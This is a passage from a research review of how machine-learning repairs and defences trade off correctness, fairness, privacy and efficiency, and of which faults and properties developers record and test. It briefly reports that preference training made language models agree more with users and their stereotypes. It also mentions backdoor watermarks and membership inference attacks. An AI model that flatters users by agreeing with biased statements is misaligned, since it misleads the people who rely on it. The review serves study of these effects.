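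This is a good reason to test a repaired model thoroughly, but it doesn't mean that every repair does serious damage. A method can miss the top group without harming anything, and some of the percentages make the harm look larger than it is. In the worst fairness result, the gap on the face pictures widened by 44%, but only from about 0.020 to 0.029, where 0 means equal treatment. You and colleagues find that most methods barely affect fairness. They also tested only image classifiers, so the figures may not apply to language models or to a loan model that uses tabular data.

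Developers can reduce the side effects by combining the old and repaired models, for example by averaging their confidence in each answer. When the researchers tried this with Apricot on the face pictures, fairness and robustness declined less, and the combined system lost fewer correct answers and stayed fairly accurate. However, it is less efficient because it has to run two models for every prediction.

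### Backward compatibility

Suppose the lender repairs its loan model, and the new version is right for 910 of the 1,000 test applicants instead of 900. It corrects 40 of the old model's 100 errors but misclassifies 30 applicants whom the old model classified correctly.

Backward compatibility requires that an updated model not get cases wrong that the previous version got right. You et al. define the failure rate as the probability that the new model is wrong when the old one was right, which here is 30 in 900, or 3.3%. In their experiments, they report the negative flip rate, which divides the same 30 cases by all 1,000 test cases and gives 3%.

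Accuracy can stay the same while many individual predictions change. Editable Training, another model-level method, left accuracy on CIFAR-10S at about 65.5%, but 12.45% of the test images went from being classified correctly to incorrectly. About as many must have changed in the other direction, so roughly a quarter of the images were affected in total.

These changes matter because people learn where a model is reliable. You et al. give the example of doctors who rely on their experience with an older diagnostic model after it is updated, which could lead to a misdiagnosis. A loan officer who knows that the model judges farmers well may likewise have stopped checking its decisions about them.

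Backward compatibility is not one of the eight properties. Zhang and colleagues include regression testing, which checks that a repair has not caused new problems, but only as a step in the testing workflow. Their robustness formula allows perturbations of the learning program, so a tester could treat the update as one. That would give *r* = 0.90 − 0.91 = −0.01, which looks like a slight improvement and does not show the 30 new errors.

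Backward compatibility could be a ninth property because users can reasonably require it and testers can measure it, even though it compares two versions of a system and the other eight properties describe only one. Model relevance, which is already among the eight, does not meet both conditions.

Repair methods that corrected more errors usually caused more new ones. GenMuNN, a neuron-level method, caused almost no new errors, but it also corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

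### Overfitting and memorisation as shared causes

You et al. mostly offer plausible guesses about why a repair affects other properties. Duddu et al. propose a more general explanation for a related problem, in which a defence against one risk raises or lowers another risk. They suggest overfitting and memorisation underlie these interactions.

Overfitting shows up over a whole dataset, whereas memorisation concerns a single record:

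memorisation = Pr[correct on the record, if trained with it] − Pr[correct on the record, if trained without it]

Suppose 95% of the models trained with a borrower's record predict that borrower's outcome correctly, but only 20% of those trained without it do. The record's memorisation score is the difference, 0.75. A model can memorise a few unusual borrowers without a noticeable gap between training and test accuracy. Some memorisation is useful, because a model may have no other way to get rare cases right.

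Duddu and colleagues list eight factors that influence overfitting or memorisation, including the size of the training set, the number of rare cases, the model's capacity, and how differently the model behaves on training records and new ones. To predict an interaction, a developer looks for a factor that links the defence to the other risk. If the defence increases the factor and the factor increases the risk, the defence should increase the risk. If the two effects have opposite directions, the risk should fall.

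**Adversarial training and membership inference.** Adversarial training makes a model robust by training it on altered inputs. The model must give the right answer for each training record and for everything close to it, so its decision boundary has to curve around individual records. It isn't trained on the inputs close to new records, so its behaviour on training records and new ones differs more than it would after ordinary training. Membership inference uses this difference to infer whether a record was in the training data. The risk grows with the model's capacity and shrinks with more training data.

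This case also exposes a weakness of the framework. Adversarial training and membership inference share six factors, and four of them predict a lower risk. For example, adversarial training moves most records further from the decision boundary, which should make them harder to identify. The framework gives the right answer only if an expert decides that the difference between training and new records matters most, which is easier to do when the answer is already known.

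Private training with DP-SGD puts small groups at a disadvantage because it caps each record's influence and adds noise. Suppose 950 of 1,000 past borrowers have regular salaries and 50 have seasonal incomes. If the cap is one unit per record, the salaried borrowers can together move the model by up to 950 units and the seasonal workers by only 50, while the noise is the same for both. The noise is therefore more likely to obscure what the model could learn from the seasonal workers' records. Unusual records also tend to call for larger corrections, so the cap removes more of their influence.

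The model's accuracy then falls most for the seasonal workers, and a smaller ε widens the gap. The privacy defence has caused a fairness failure by preventing the memorisation that helped with rare cases. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge that their prediction method does not properly cover this interaction, because its factor for rare cases is based on rare labels, such as an uncommon diagnosis, and not on small groups of people.

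Explaining a model's decisions can reveal what the model has already memorised. It cannot make the model memorise more, because it doesn't require retraining. Some explanations score each feature's influence, and these scores reflect how close a record lies to the decision boundary. That distance tends to differ between training records and new ones, so an attacker can use the scores to infer whether a record was in the training data (membership inference). Other explanations show the training records that most influenced a decision, which discloses those records directly.

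Counterfactual explanations can make a model easier to copy. If the lender tells a refused applicant that a debt below 15 would have led to approval, it reveals a point on the model's boundary. A rival who collects enough of these points can copy the model with fewer queries than it would need using decisions alone. But the EU's Court of Justice suggested that this kind of explanation could be sufficient, so a lender may have to accept some of this risk to meet its legal duty.

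### Two predictions tested

Explaining known interactions is easier than predicting new ones, so Duddu and colleagues made two predictions about interactions that they had not found in earlier work. They chose these two because they already had convenient code for them.

Researchers first predicted that making a model fair across groups would make it harder for an attacker to reconstruct a person's data from the model's output. Fairness training makes the outputs for different groups more alike, so each output should reveal less about the person. They trained models on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000, with and without fairness training.

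With 10 features per person, fairness training raised the attacker's reconstruction error from 0.85 to 0.95, as predicted. It also reduced the model's accuracy from 84.4% to 78.0%, but this loss alone does not seem to explain the higher error. With 20 features, fairness training again reduced accuracy, from 84.7% to 80.3%, while the reconstruction error stayed at 0.93. Duddu and colleagues had expected the privacy benefit to disappear with more features, because these make reconstruction harder anyway.

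The second prediction was that explanations would help an attacker learn overall properties of the training data, such as the share of women. The attacker saw only the explanations and had to tell whether a model's training data contained 50% women or some other share. For most shares, the attacker was right more often than the 50% of the time expected from guessing.

Memorisation seemed to matter here too. When the alternative was 10% women, the attacker's accuracy was 48% to 53% against a network with about 5,800 parameters, depending on the explanation method, and 70% to 74% against one with about 733,000. The two networks predicted income about equally well, so their own accuracy does not explain the difference in the attacker's.

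This second experiment supports a narrower claim than the one predicted. It shows that explanations contain information about the training data, but the model's predictions alone may reveal just as much. Testing whether releasing explanations increases the risk would have required comparing an attacker who sees both with one who sees only the predictions.

Two successful predictions are encouraging, but they are limited evidence for a framework with so many possible interactions. Duddu and colleagues say that the framework identifies correlations rather than causes. According to *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for measuring these interactions, a comprehensive evaluation of the factors is still missing.

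### When one defence undoes another

A developer who adds several defences also has to know whether they work together. *Combining Machine Learning Defenses without Conflicts* (Duddu, Zhang and Asokan, 2024) identifies two main causes of conflict. A later defence may overwrite the changes an earlier one made or remove a weakness that the earlier one relied on.

Some watermarks are backdoors, weaknesses that a model's owner plants to be able to prove that the model was stolen. Adversarial training tends to suppress backdoors, so it can erase this proof while making the model more robust.

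The researchers turned these causes into a short procedure for deciding whether two defences conflict. If both apply at the same stage (before, during or after training), they conflict when the second changes the whole model or dataset. If they apply at different stages, they conflict when the first relies on a weakness that the second removes. The researchers compared this procedure with a simpler rule, under which defences work together whenever they apply at different stages.

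The researchers scored the procedure and the simpler rule by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of compatible pairs and the share of conflicting pairs identified correctly. On eight pairs from earlier studies, the procedure scored 90% and the simpler rule 40%. On 30 new pairs that the researchers tested themselves, the scores were 86% and 36%. The second result is better evidence because the researchers had used earlier studies to design the procedure.

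The procedure doesn't account for how much the defences reduce correctness. On a task of judging from a photograph whether a person was under 30, the undefended model was right 80.3% of the time. Adversarial training reduced this to 73.4%, private training to 74.1% and fairness training to 76.9%. Two compatible defences can therefore still leave the lender with a model that is wrong too often to use.

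### Side effects in language models

Preference training changes many behaviours of a language model at once, so side effects are likely. Developers first train the model on good answers, then show it pairs of answers and train it to produce more like the one people preferred. In *More RLHF, More Trust?*, Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024) measured five properties of four small, now old models (1.4 to 7 billion parameters) before, during and after this process. People had chosen the preferred answers for general helpfulness and harmlessness.

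On average, performance on an ethics test improved by 31%, but agreement with stereotypes rose by 150%, truthfulness fell by 25% and leakage of private information rose by 12%. Toxic language hardly changed. The preferred answers were less toxic than the rejected ones, but 5.7% were still highly toxic, so the first stage of training taught the models some toxicity, which the second stage then reduced.

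Li and colleagues suggest that the models became more stereotyped because training for helpfulness taught them to agree with users. This tendency could also explain part of the improvement in ethics. The stereotype test measured whether the model agreed with biased statements, so "yes" was the wrong answer. In the ethics test, the model had to say whether each act was against human morality, and since every act was immoral, "yes" was always right. A model that had only learned to say "yes" more often would therefore seem both more biased and more ethical. Including some harmless acts in the ethics test would have helped to separate moral judgement from a tendency to agree.

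Meng, Cong and colleagues (*One Risk Down, Another Up*, 2025) ran a broader experiment on 32 language models, each with a defence for safety, fairness or privacy. They trained 18 of the models and used 14 that other researchers had released. Risks that a defence did not target changed significantly in 77.1% of 166 measurements, rising in 83 and falling in 45.

It was hard to predict whether the other properties would improve or worsen. When used as a safety defence, DPO, a common form of preference training, made a small Llama model's judgements about privacy 28.3% worse but a larger one's 8.9% better. It also reduced agreement with stereotypes in all three models that Meng and colleagues trained with it, the opposite of what Li and colleagues found. The two teams used different models and training goals, so neither experiment supports the general claim that preference training increases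 bias.

The effects were also asymmetrical. In the models the team trained, fairness defences made privacy worse in 14 of 17 measurements, while privacy defences made fairness worse in 5 of 15 and improved it in 6.

Simple tests sometimes missed the damage. After a safety defence was applied, a Mistral model was no more likely than before to answer direct requests for private information. But leakage rose by 60.1% on prompts that asked it to complete email addresses that might have been in its training data.

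Any further training might cause such changes, so for four cases in which a defence had increased another risk, Meng and colleagues also trained models on school mathematics for the same number of steps. The mathematics training reduced that risk in two cases and increased it in the other two, but only by about a third as much as the defence had. This suggests that the defences themselves caused most of the increase in risk in these four cases.

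The team then looked for a mechanism inside the models and found neurons that had opposite effects on the risk the defence was meant to reduce and the risk it increased. Restoring these neurons to their original activity partly reversed the increase. In five selected cases, preventing the defence from changing these neurons during training offset between 35% and 196% of the increase, while the defence still met its goal. This is stronger evidence of a shared cause than a correlation, because the researchers intervened on the suspected cause.

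The 77.1% figure should be read with caution because the researchers ran each model five times with different random choices of words but did not retrain it. The significance tests therefore show that a particular trained model differs from its original, but another training run with the same defence might produce a different side effect.

### Shared causes and separate tests

These experiments show that trade-offs exist, and some help to explain them, but they cannot show how often the trade-offs matter in use, because the researchers choose the defence, the attack and what the attacker knows. For example, in the reconstruction experiment, Duddu and colleagues gave the attacker an exact copy of the target model to practise on. Higher vulnerability to membership inference may never harm anyone if the model was trained on public weather records, but it could be serious for a clinic's model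 even if only one person tries the attack.

The results show that the eight properties are not independent, but they also support the view of Zhang and colleagues that each should have its own tests. When fairness improves, the size and even the direction of the change in privacy depend on the defence, the model and the data, so the lender can't calculate one property from the other. It has to measure both, and measure them again whenever it changes the model to improve either one.

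## Defects recorded in code repositories

Defect records, unlike experiments, describe faults that developers ran into while building their own systems. Most come from GitHub, where developers share code and log faults and repairs, and from Stack Overflow, where programmers ask one another for help. Studies of these records usually sort faults by cause, so identifying the properties each fault can violate takes a separate step.

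### A taxonomy of 375 faults

Several later studies build on *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems*, a 2019 classification by Humbatova, Jahangirova and colleagues. Deep learning means training neural networks with many layers. The classification covers faults in programs that use TensorFlow, Keras or PyTorch, but excludes general programming errors and faults in the frameworks themselves.

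The researchers first examined written records. In a sample of 100 from GitHub, 97 concerned general programming errors, so they kept only GitHub records containing at least one of 105 relevant words, such as "layer" or "tensor". They then read 1,059 records: 477 Stack Overflow discussions, 271 GitHub fault reports and proposed changes, and 311 saved changes to code. At least two researchers labelled the cause of each problem. Only 149 records described a fault specific to deep learning.

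They also interviewed 20 people, half researchers and half practitioners, for an average of 37 minutes each. The interviews supplied the other 226 faults. This number includes repeat mentions, so a fault that five people described counts five times.

Humbatova and colleagues grouped the 375 faults into 92 specific types, the "leaves" of the taxonomy, under five top categories:

- *Model*: the network has the wrong type, size or layers.
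- *Tensors and inputs*: data have the wrong shape, type or format. A tensor is a grid of numbers, such as a table with one row per borrower and one column per feature.
- *Training*: the data are poor, a preparation step is missing, or a setting is badly chosen. This is the largest category.
- *GPU usage*: the program misuses the graphics processors that do the calculations.
- *API*: the developer calls the framework's functions incorrectly.

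The artefacts and the interviews revealed very different faults. No interviewee mentioned an API fault, while 27 of the 92 leaves came only from interviews, as did the whole "training process" subcategory, which includes mismanaged memory and a failure to add varied copies of the training data. The researchers recognised another subcategory, "training data quality", only after the interviews. A lack of training data came up 14 times in interviews but in no artefact. Wrong tensor shapes appeared in 21 artefacts but only 5 times in interviews.

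This difference makes sense because a wrong shape usually stops the program with an error message, and a stranger can often find the mistake in a few lines of code. Stack Overflow users can't tell from a lender's code that its past borrowers are unlike its future ones.

To validate the taxonomy, the researchers asked 21 other developers whether they had ever encountered each of 15 categories of fault. At least half had encountered 13 of them. Training data faults were the most widely encountered, by 95% of the developers, and 78% of those who had encountered them said they took a lot of effort to fix. Wrong tensor shapes had affected 67%, none of whom said they took a lot of effort to fix. The written records therefore contain many faults that are easy to fix and few that are hard to fix. The survey supports the categories but not their frequencies, because it asked only whether a developer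 had ever encountered a fault. Thirteen of the 21 developers were also the researchers' contacts.

### Newer systems, newer faults

The taxonomy predates today's language models, which rely on attention, a mechanism that determines how much each word in a text affects the processing of the others. For *Why Attention Fails* (2025), Jahan, Sharma and colleagues collected 555 faults in networks that use attention. Only 27.6% fitted the 2019 taxonomy, 20.4% were general programming errors, and the remaining 52% needed seven new categories, such as errors in the masks that hide parts of a text from the model. The researchers had searched for words such as "attention" and "transformer", which probably raised the share of faults that needed new categories. But none of 384 faults from older kinds of network fitted the new categories, so the categories seem specific to attention.

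Agents, which use language models to plan and carry out tasks with software tools, have needed another list of faults. In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) sampled 385 faults from 13,602 GitHub records and sorted them into 34 types. The largest group, with 72 faults, concerns installing and updating the software an agent depends on. Of 145 practitioners surveyed, 83.8% said the list covered the faults they had met, though some said it left out failures of meaning and of coordination between agents.

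Lists of properties should last longer than lists of causes, which go out of date as the technology changes. A lender, for example, wants a prompt and correct answer whatever kind of network produces it.

### How real are the "real" faults?

Researchers who develop tools for finding or repairing faults test them on fault benchmarks, collections that pair each faulty program with a repaired version. Many of these programs are reconstructions from incomplete posts. Jahangirova, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Real Faults in Deep Learning Fault Benchmarks*, examined five such collections and found 305 faults suitable for checking. They set four conditions:

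1. The faulty code matches the code in the original post or repository.
2. The repair matches the one reported there.
3. The training data are the same.
4. The training data are realistic.

Only 47 faults (15.4%) met all four conditions. One benchmark fault came from a post about predicting the toxicity of chemicals, whose author got a zero whenever the true value was negative. The benchmark version trains the model on the true values that the post listed as examples, arranged in eight columns, instead of the original dataset, so the program no longer has anything to do with the original task.

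The 15.4% figure makes the benchmarks look somewhat worse than they are. One collection contains 142 tensor-shape faults, and only one of them met all four conditions, mostly because the collection's training data were invented. But realistic data matters little for a shape error. Among the other 163 faults, 46 (28%) met all four conditions. When Jahangirova and colleagues chose which faults to run, they dropped the two data conditions for the tensor-shape collection. This gave them 90 faults, of which they reproduced 49.

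*Fault Localisation and Repair for DL Systems* (2025) kept only nine faults from DeepFD, one of the five benchmarks, after trying to reproduce them. Two of these are doubtful because they come from posts that Jahangirova and colleagues use as examples of poor realism. In one, the training data consist of rows of ones and rows of zeros. In the other, the developer had rescaled the labels instead of the test images, and correcting this mistake raised accuracy from 10% to 95%. The benchmark's repair also changed the batch size and two activation functions (formulas inside the network). The accepted answer had suggested neither change.

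Because usable real faults are scarce, researchers often plant artificial ones, called mutants. *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski, 2025) compared planting faults in the data or training program with changing a finished model. The first method produced mutants that resembled real faults more closely, in that test inputs that exposed the mutant were more likely to expose the real fault too. It also took far more computing time, because each mutant requires retraining. Three of the four sources of real faults in this comparison are among the benchmarks that Jahangirova and colleagues criticise, so the standard used to judge realism is uncertain.

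These problems affect claims about testing and repair tools more than the 2019 taxonomy, which is based on reading the original posts, not on reconstructed programs.

### Tracing six faults to properties

Humbatova and colleagues deliberately ignored the effects of faults in their 2019 taxonomy. An earlier study of TensorFlow programs had split mistakes in a network's structure into two classes, depending on whether they caused wrong results or inefficiency. The 2019 taxonomy merges these classes because the developer made the same kind of mistake in both cases.

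The table lists the properties that six faults from the taxonomy could violate in the loan model. It does not show how often these violations occur.

| Fault | What might happen | Properties at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong loss function (the measure of error that training reduces) | The model learns to predict repayment well and default badly, or serves a large group at a small one's expense. | Correctness, fairness |
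| Wrong tensor shape | The program compares each prediction with every borrower's label. | Correctness, efficiency |
| Missing preprocessing | Monthly and yearly incomes stay mixed, or account numbers stay in the training text. | Correctness, fairness, privacy |
| Unrepresentative training data | The model has seen few self-employed people. It misjudges them, and memorises the few it has seen. | Correctness, robustness, fairness, privacy |
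| Poor learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) | Training takes days, stops before the model has learned the pattern, or never settles. | Correctness, model relevance, efficiency |
| Misuse of a framework call | The program uses a slow routine, mixes up two applicants' texts, or runs code hidden in a downloaded model file. | Correctness, efficiency, privacy, security |

The tensor-shape fault is the least obvious. Suppose the program stores 1,000 predictions as a row and the 1,000 labels as a column. Some frameworks do not stop with an error, but stretch both into a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 and subtract every label from every prediction. If training minimises the squared differences, the average error for a prediction *p* is

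(1/*n*) Σ (*p* − *y*ⱼ)² = (*p* − *ȳ*)² + the variance of the labels

where *y*ⱼ is 1 for a borrower who repaid and 0 for one who defaulted, and *ȳ* is the average label. The error is smallest when *p* equals *ȳ*. If 80% of past borrowers repaid, the model learns to give every applicant an 80% chance and approves them all. Each pass through the data also calculates a million differences instead of a thousand. The robustness formula would miss this, just as it misses a model that refuses everyone.

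Developers interviewed by Humbatova and colleagues reported similar cases. One had loaded images with their dimensions in the wrong order, and the program ran anyway. Another found that changing the learning rate by a factor of 10 or 100 could alter accuracy by 10% to 15%.

Jahan and colleagues describe two faults involving masks that violate different properties. In one, supplying a mask to a fast attention routine made the program switch to a slower routine without warning, which is an efficiency failure. In the other, a program processed several texts together without proper masking, and information from one text appeared in the output for another. If a lender's language model summarised bank statements this way, one applicant's finances could appear in another's summary, which would violate correctness and privacy.

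The relation between faults and properties is therefore many-to-many. A loan model might be slow because of a wrong tensor shape, a poor learning rate or a misused framework call, and all six faults can make a model less correct. Interpretability is missing from the table because it depends more on the choice of model and on what the lender tells people than on these faults.

Real cases are harder to trace because faults often occur together. Jahangirova and colleagues counted an average of 1.8 faults per benchmark entry. Some of these faults came from changes the benchmark creators had added, but the 90 more faithful entries still averaged 1.7.

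### Crashes before there is a model

Most recorded faults never reach a finished model. *A Comprehensive Study on Deep Learning Bug Characteristics* (Islam, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) found that more than 66% of the bugs taken from Stack Overflow crashed the program. It also found that 82% of bugs arose while developers were preparing data, choosing a model or training it.

A crash during training violates none of the eight properties if they are read as requirements on a trained model, because no trained model exists yet. It violates the requirement that the learning program run to completion. Zhang and colleagues' definition of efficiency covers a program that hangs, but extending it to crashes would class a crash caused by a mistyped layer size as an efficiency failure. A crash after release is different because an applicant is waiting for an answer. The lender could record it as a correctness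 failure or, following ISO/IEC 25010, as an availability failure.

The word "performance" can also be misleading in defect studies. The 2019 study by Islam and colleagues links one cause of "bad performance" to non-functional requirements. However, its example, a model whose accuracy stuck at about 55% until the developer changed the training algorithm, is a correctness failure in Zhang and colleagues' terms.

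### When instructions make an agent fail

An experiment with agents separates the cause of a failure from the property it violates more clearly than most repository records do. In *Agent Skills Can Be Harmful*, Dong, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied skills, which are files of reusable instructions that an agent loads for a certain kind of task. They ran the same tasks with different skills and with none, keeping the model, software and automatic checks fixed. They blamed a skill for a functional failure if the agent failed the check with that skill but passed it with a similar skill or none. After discarding duplicates and cases with weak evidence, they kept 125 of 315 candidates.

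All 125 are correctness failures by property. This follows from the method, since every one is an output that failed a check of whether the agent had done the task. The causes fall into four groups:

| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty task implementation | 86 (68.8%) | The agent reported a percentage as a plain ratio, so the values were 100 times too small. |
| Output in the wrong place | 24 (19.2%) | The agent wrote plausible files but put them in the wrong folder. |
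| Mismatched software environment | 13 (10.4%) | The agent tested its work with a newer version of a library than the check used. |
| Skill unsuited to the task | 2 (1.6%) | The agent took a required step to be outside the skill's scope and left it out. |

A developer could not tell from the label "correctness" which of these to repair. The first might need clearer examples in the skill, and the second a rule that the task's own file paths take priority. Nearly all the harmful skills were relevant to their tasks, so a filter for irrelevant skills would have prevented very few failures.

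Dong and colleagues also found 182 efficiency regressions, in which both runs passed but one used more tokens and more time, and at least one of these more than doubled. The most common cause was excessive checking after the work was done (67 cases). In another 22 cases, the skill led the agent to use unreliable or incompatible software, which it then had to repair. If the agent failed to repair such a problem, the researchers counted the case as a functional failure instead. The same fault in a skill can therefore violate efficiency or correctness, depending on whether the agent repairs the resulting problem.

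A skill also has no obvious place among Zhang and colleagues' three components. The agent reads it only after the model is trained, so it is neither training data nor part of the learning program or framework.

The study used one agent program and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, so the proportions may differ for other programs or models. The proportions also don't measure how often skills cause harm, because the researchers went looking for failures.

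### What repository records miss

Silent failures are probably the largest gap in these records. *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) explains that software can detect a crash from its error message and a hang from a time limit, while a silent bug may only make an output wrong or a calculation slower. Someone has to suspect a problem before they can report it. For *Silent Bugs in Deep Learning Frameworks* (2021), researchers went through 1,168 TensorFlow reports to find 77 silent bugs they could reproduce.

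Estimates of the share of faults that are silent vary widely. Islam, Ayon and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Fail*, studied 1,268 agent bugs and labelled 1.6% of those from Stack Overflow and 5.6% of those from GitHub as silent failures. Their definition covers only tasks that fail without leaving a record, and they counted incorrect outputs separately, at about 15% to 17%. Jahan and colleagues used a broader definition and found that 36% of attention faults were either silent or appeared only after long use or in rare conditions. Neither study's figures include silent faults that nobody has noticed.

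Fairness and privacy complaints almost never appear. The 2026 study by Islam and colleagues uses 14 labels for the effects of bugs, and none concerns fairness, privacy, security or robustness. Efficiency problems, labelled as slow output or overuse of resources, make up less than 2% of the bugs. They are more common in reports about frameworks, about 10% of which concern low efficiency, according to a study that Zhang and colleagues describe. Islam and colleagues could not determine the effect of 27% of the GitHub bugs, so those bugs cannot be classified by property.

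Agents may still treat people unfairly or fail to keep their data private, even though labels for these defects are missing. An error message alerts a developer to a failure, but a refused loan applicant cannot tell from one decision whether the lender refuses other groups less often. Applicants who suspect unfairness are more likely to approach a regulator or journalist than to file a report on GitHub, so their complaints are more likely to appear in public incident records.

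The researchers' selection rules widen this gap. Shah and colleagues, for example, used closed reports and code changes that developers had accepted. If a lender's staff cannot agree on which definition of fairness their model should satisfy, they may never make a change that counts as a repair, and these rules would then exclude the failure.

Proprietary systems are mostly absent too. Jahangirova and colleagues had to exclude a set of 60 industrial programs because its owners could not release them. Even public projects have gaps, because developers often upload a model only once it works well, without the earlier failed versions. This helps explain why 84% of the benchmark faults come from Stack Overflow, despite its incomplete code and many beginners' questions. Jahangirova and colleagues suggest recording developers' work as they build models. This would be expensive, but it could capture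 the data and training problems that Humbatova and colleagues learned about only through interviews.

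## What researchers and developers test

Defect records contain only the failures that somebody noticed, and people are more likely to notice a failure they test for. Research papers, the test code in software projects and practitioners' accounts each give some idea of which properties people test.

### Research papers

In their 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues found that 38.7% of the papers (about 55) tested correctness, 26.8% (about 38) robustness or security, and 12.0% (about 17) fairness. Model relevance, interpretability, efficiency and privacy had fewer than six papers each, and the remaining papers discussed testing in general.

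Some of these properties are hard to study. Researchers can seldom calculate relevance, and tests of interpretability mostly rely on people's judgement.

Available data may also have influenced what researchers studied. Zhang and colleagues list 37 common datasets and the properties that researchers test with them. Ten are for fairness, including credit records and the COMPAS data, but none are for privacy, efficiency or interpretability. This could help explain why researchers have studied fairness so much more than interpretability, even though both lack an agreed definition. The list also reflects what researchers had already chosen to study, so their choices could have influenced which datasets became common.

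The search terms "test" and "bug" probably lowered some of the counts, because papers on extracting private records from a model or making a model faster may use neither word.

Newer reviews show that fairness testing has grown. *Contexts Matter* (2024) searched five years of research on fairness testing and kept 53 of 485 papers. That is about three times as many fairness-testing papers as in the 2019 survey, even though *Contexts Matter* kept only papers that specified their fairness measure and mentioned the context of the test. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) includes at least eight papers on fairness testing from 2020 to 2024.

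Both reviews cover only fairness, so they don't show whether it now has a larger share of the research. Hamdani and colleagues cover AI quality more broadly, up to January 2026, but sort their 33 studies by the problem addressed rather than by property. The other properties' shares have probably changed too. For example, interpretability probably has more than a handful of papers today, because the 2019 count predates the research on whether a language model's written reasoning is faithful.

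### Test code in 11 projects

Researchers look for problems that are new enough to publish, while developers write tests to keep their own software working. *An empirical study of testing machine learning in the wild* (Openja, Khomh and colleagues, 2023) examined the test code of 11 popular open-source projects, including Apollo, a self-driving system; DeepSpeech, which transcribes speech; and paperless-ng, which organises scanned documents.

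The researchers began with 29,972 GitHub repositories and took the 500 with the most stars. Of these, 138 contained a machine-learning model and had enough tests, activity and releases. The researchers then kept only projects with tests in Python or C/C++, which left 11. This last rule removed 127 projects, which is surprising because Python and C/C++ are the main languages for machine learning.

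They drew a random sample of test cases from each project, 1,588 in total. A test case is a group of small checks on one piece of code. Six people divided the labelling among themselves, and the first author handled 800 cases. They started from Zhang and colleagues' eight properties and worked in four steps:

1. Read the code under test and its documentation to learn what problem it solves.
2. Work out which inputs the algorithm expects and which outputs it should give.
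3. Look at how the test compares the actual output with the expected one, and label the requirement it checks.
4. Group similar labels, and settle disagreements with the help of another expert.

A test could receive several labels. Checking that a function adds 3 to every number in a list tests correctness, and checking that ten runs of it give the same result tests consistency.

The team ended up with 17 properties, though their discussion section says 16. Nine of the 17 correspond roughly to the original eight:

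| Original property | Label in the test-code study |
|---|---|
| Correctness | Correctness; consistency |
| Model relevance | None (overfitting tests count as "bias and fairness") |
| Robustness | Data poisoning; adversarial perturbation |
| Security and data privacy | Security and privacy, as one label |
| Efficiency | Efficiency; scalability |
| Fairness | Bias and fairness |
| Interpretability | Explainability and interpretability |

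The other eight labels are new. Four concern data: whether records are unique, whether they are up to date, how variables relate to one another, and whether data from several sources fit together. One Apollo test, for example, checks that the system discards outdated radar objects. Two concern whether the surrounding software works on different platforms and whether it can do several things at once. The last two are uncertainty and anomalies. Most of the new labels arose because the team studied whole systems, not just trained models.

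Correctness, consistency, efficiency and "data poisoning" appear in at least 90% of the projects. The "data poisoning" label includes tests of whether a program tolerates accidental errors in its training data. Similarly, "adversarial perturbation" includes tests with random or invalid inputs, not only inputs chosen by an adversary.

Correctness and consistency are tested most often, largely because many of the tests check ordinary code. One Apollo test evaluates a polynomial and compares the results with known answers, so the oracle problem does not arise. On average, only 27% of a project's tests examine a model in isolation, while 29.2% are unit tests, which check individual pieces of code, and 18.4% examine input data.

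Consistency, like efficiency, is easy to test without knowing the right answer. A developer can run the loan model twice on the same applicant and compare the results. A fairness test requires a trained model, applicants whose sex or ethnicity is known, and a choice between conflicting definitions of fairness. It may also be too slow for a test suite that developers run after every change.

Fairness, security and privacy are rarely tested in any of the four application areas. The table gives two figures where Openja and colleagues report different values in different parts of their paper.

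| Application area | Tests of bias and fairness | Tests of security and privacy |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 6% | None |
| Computer vision | 3.9% or 5% | 2% |
| Language and speech | 2% | 0.5% or 1% |
| Application platforms, such as drug discovery | 2% | 0.9% or 2% |

Even the low fairness figures are probably too high, because they include tests for overfitting and tests that switch a network layer's "bias parameter" on and off. This parameter is a constant in the layer's calculation and is unrelated to unequal treatment of people. The project with the highest share, 6.3%, is deepchem, a library for drug discovery and other sciences. The 6% for recommendation is also hard to explain, because lightfm, the only recommendation project reported to have such tests, has 3.8%.

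Security and privacy tests appear in five projects. Paperless-ng has the highest share, at 6.5%, which makes sense because it stores people's documents. Its tests cover encryption, user sessions and access rights, which protect the stored files. They do not check whether an attacker could recover training data from the model.

Only three projects have regression tests. One of them, nupic, runs a set of standard experiments after each change and fails the new version if its predictions become less accurate. A lender with a test like this would notice if an update reduced the loan model's correct predictions from 900 to 850, but the test would not check backward compatibility.

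### What practitioners say they test

Lewis and colleagues, who developed the Software Engineering Institute's quality model, surveyed practitioners in August and September 2025 to check whether the model was relevant. They invited people from a government technology centre, a software research institute and a large industrial organisation, and received 22 complete responses. They asked participants to name properties in their own words, which a survey should ideally do before showing the list of qualities.

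The participants gave 128 answers, which the researchers sorted into 44 groups. About 19% concerned accuracy and related measures. Inference quality, latency and bias made up about 6% each. Two answers mentioned fairness and one mentioned privacy.

Accuracy testing is probably more common than it looks from the 19% figure. That share is about 24 answers, or slightly more than one per participant, so nearly everyone may have mentioned accuracy. But fewer people may have done so, because someone who listed accuracy, recall and another such measure would have given several answers.

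The question also asked which properties participants "do (or should)" test, so some answers may list properties that participants only thought they should test. More than half of the participants had at most read about quality attributes, and they may have tested properties that they did not think to list.

Participants also rated the 30 attributes in the quality model for importance and difficulty of testing. They rated reliability, testability, deployability, functional correctness and robustness as the most important. Explainability was among the five least important, and opinions on fairness were mixed. They rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest to test, and response time and resource use as among the easiest.

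These ratings suggest that difficulty discourages some testing, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because participants did not rate every difficult attribute as unimportant. Lewis and colleagues suggest that fairness and similar attributes may also have received mixed ratings because participants assume someone else deals with them while preparing the data.

Studies of practitioners reviewed by Hamdani and colleagues also suggest organisational causes. Brower-Sinning and others reported that model developers often test only a few properties because they are told too little about the design of the wider system. For example, a lender's developers cannot test a half-second limit on predictions if nobody has told them that applicants expect an answer within ten seconds. Habibullah and others, and Indykov and others, examined how practitioners struggle to prioritise non-functional requirements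 and decide how to measure them.

### What the testing tools can measure

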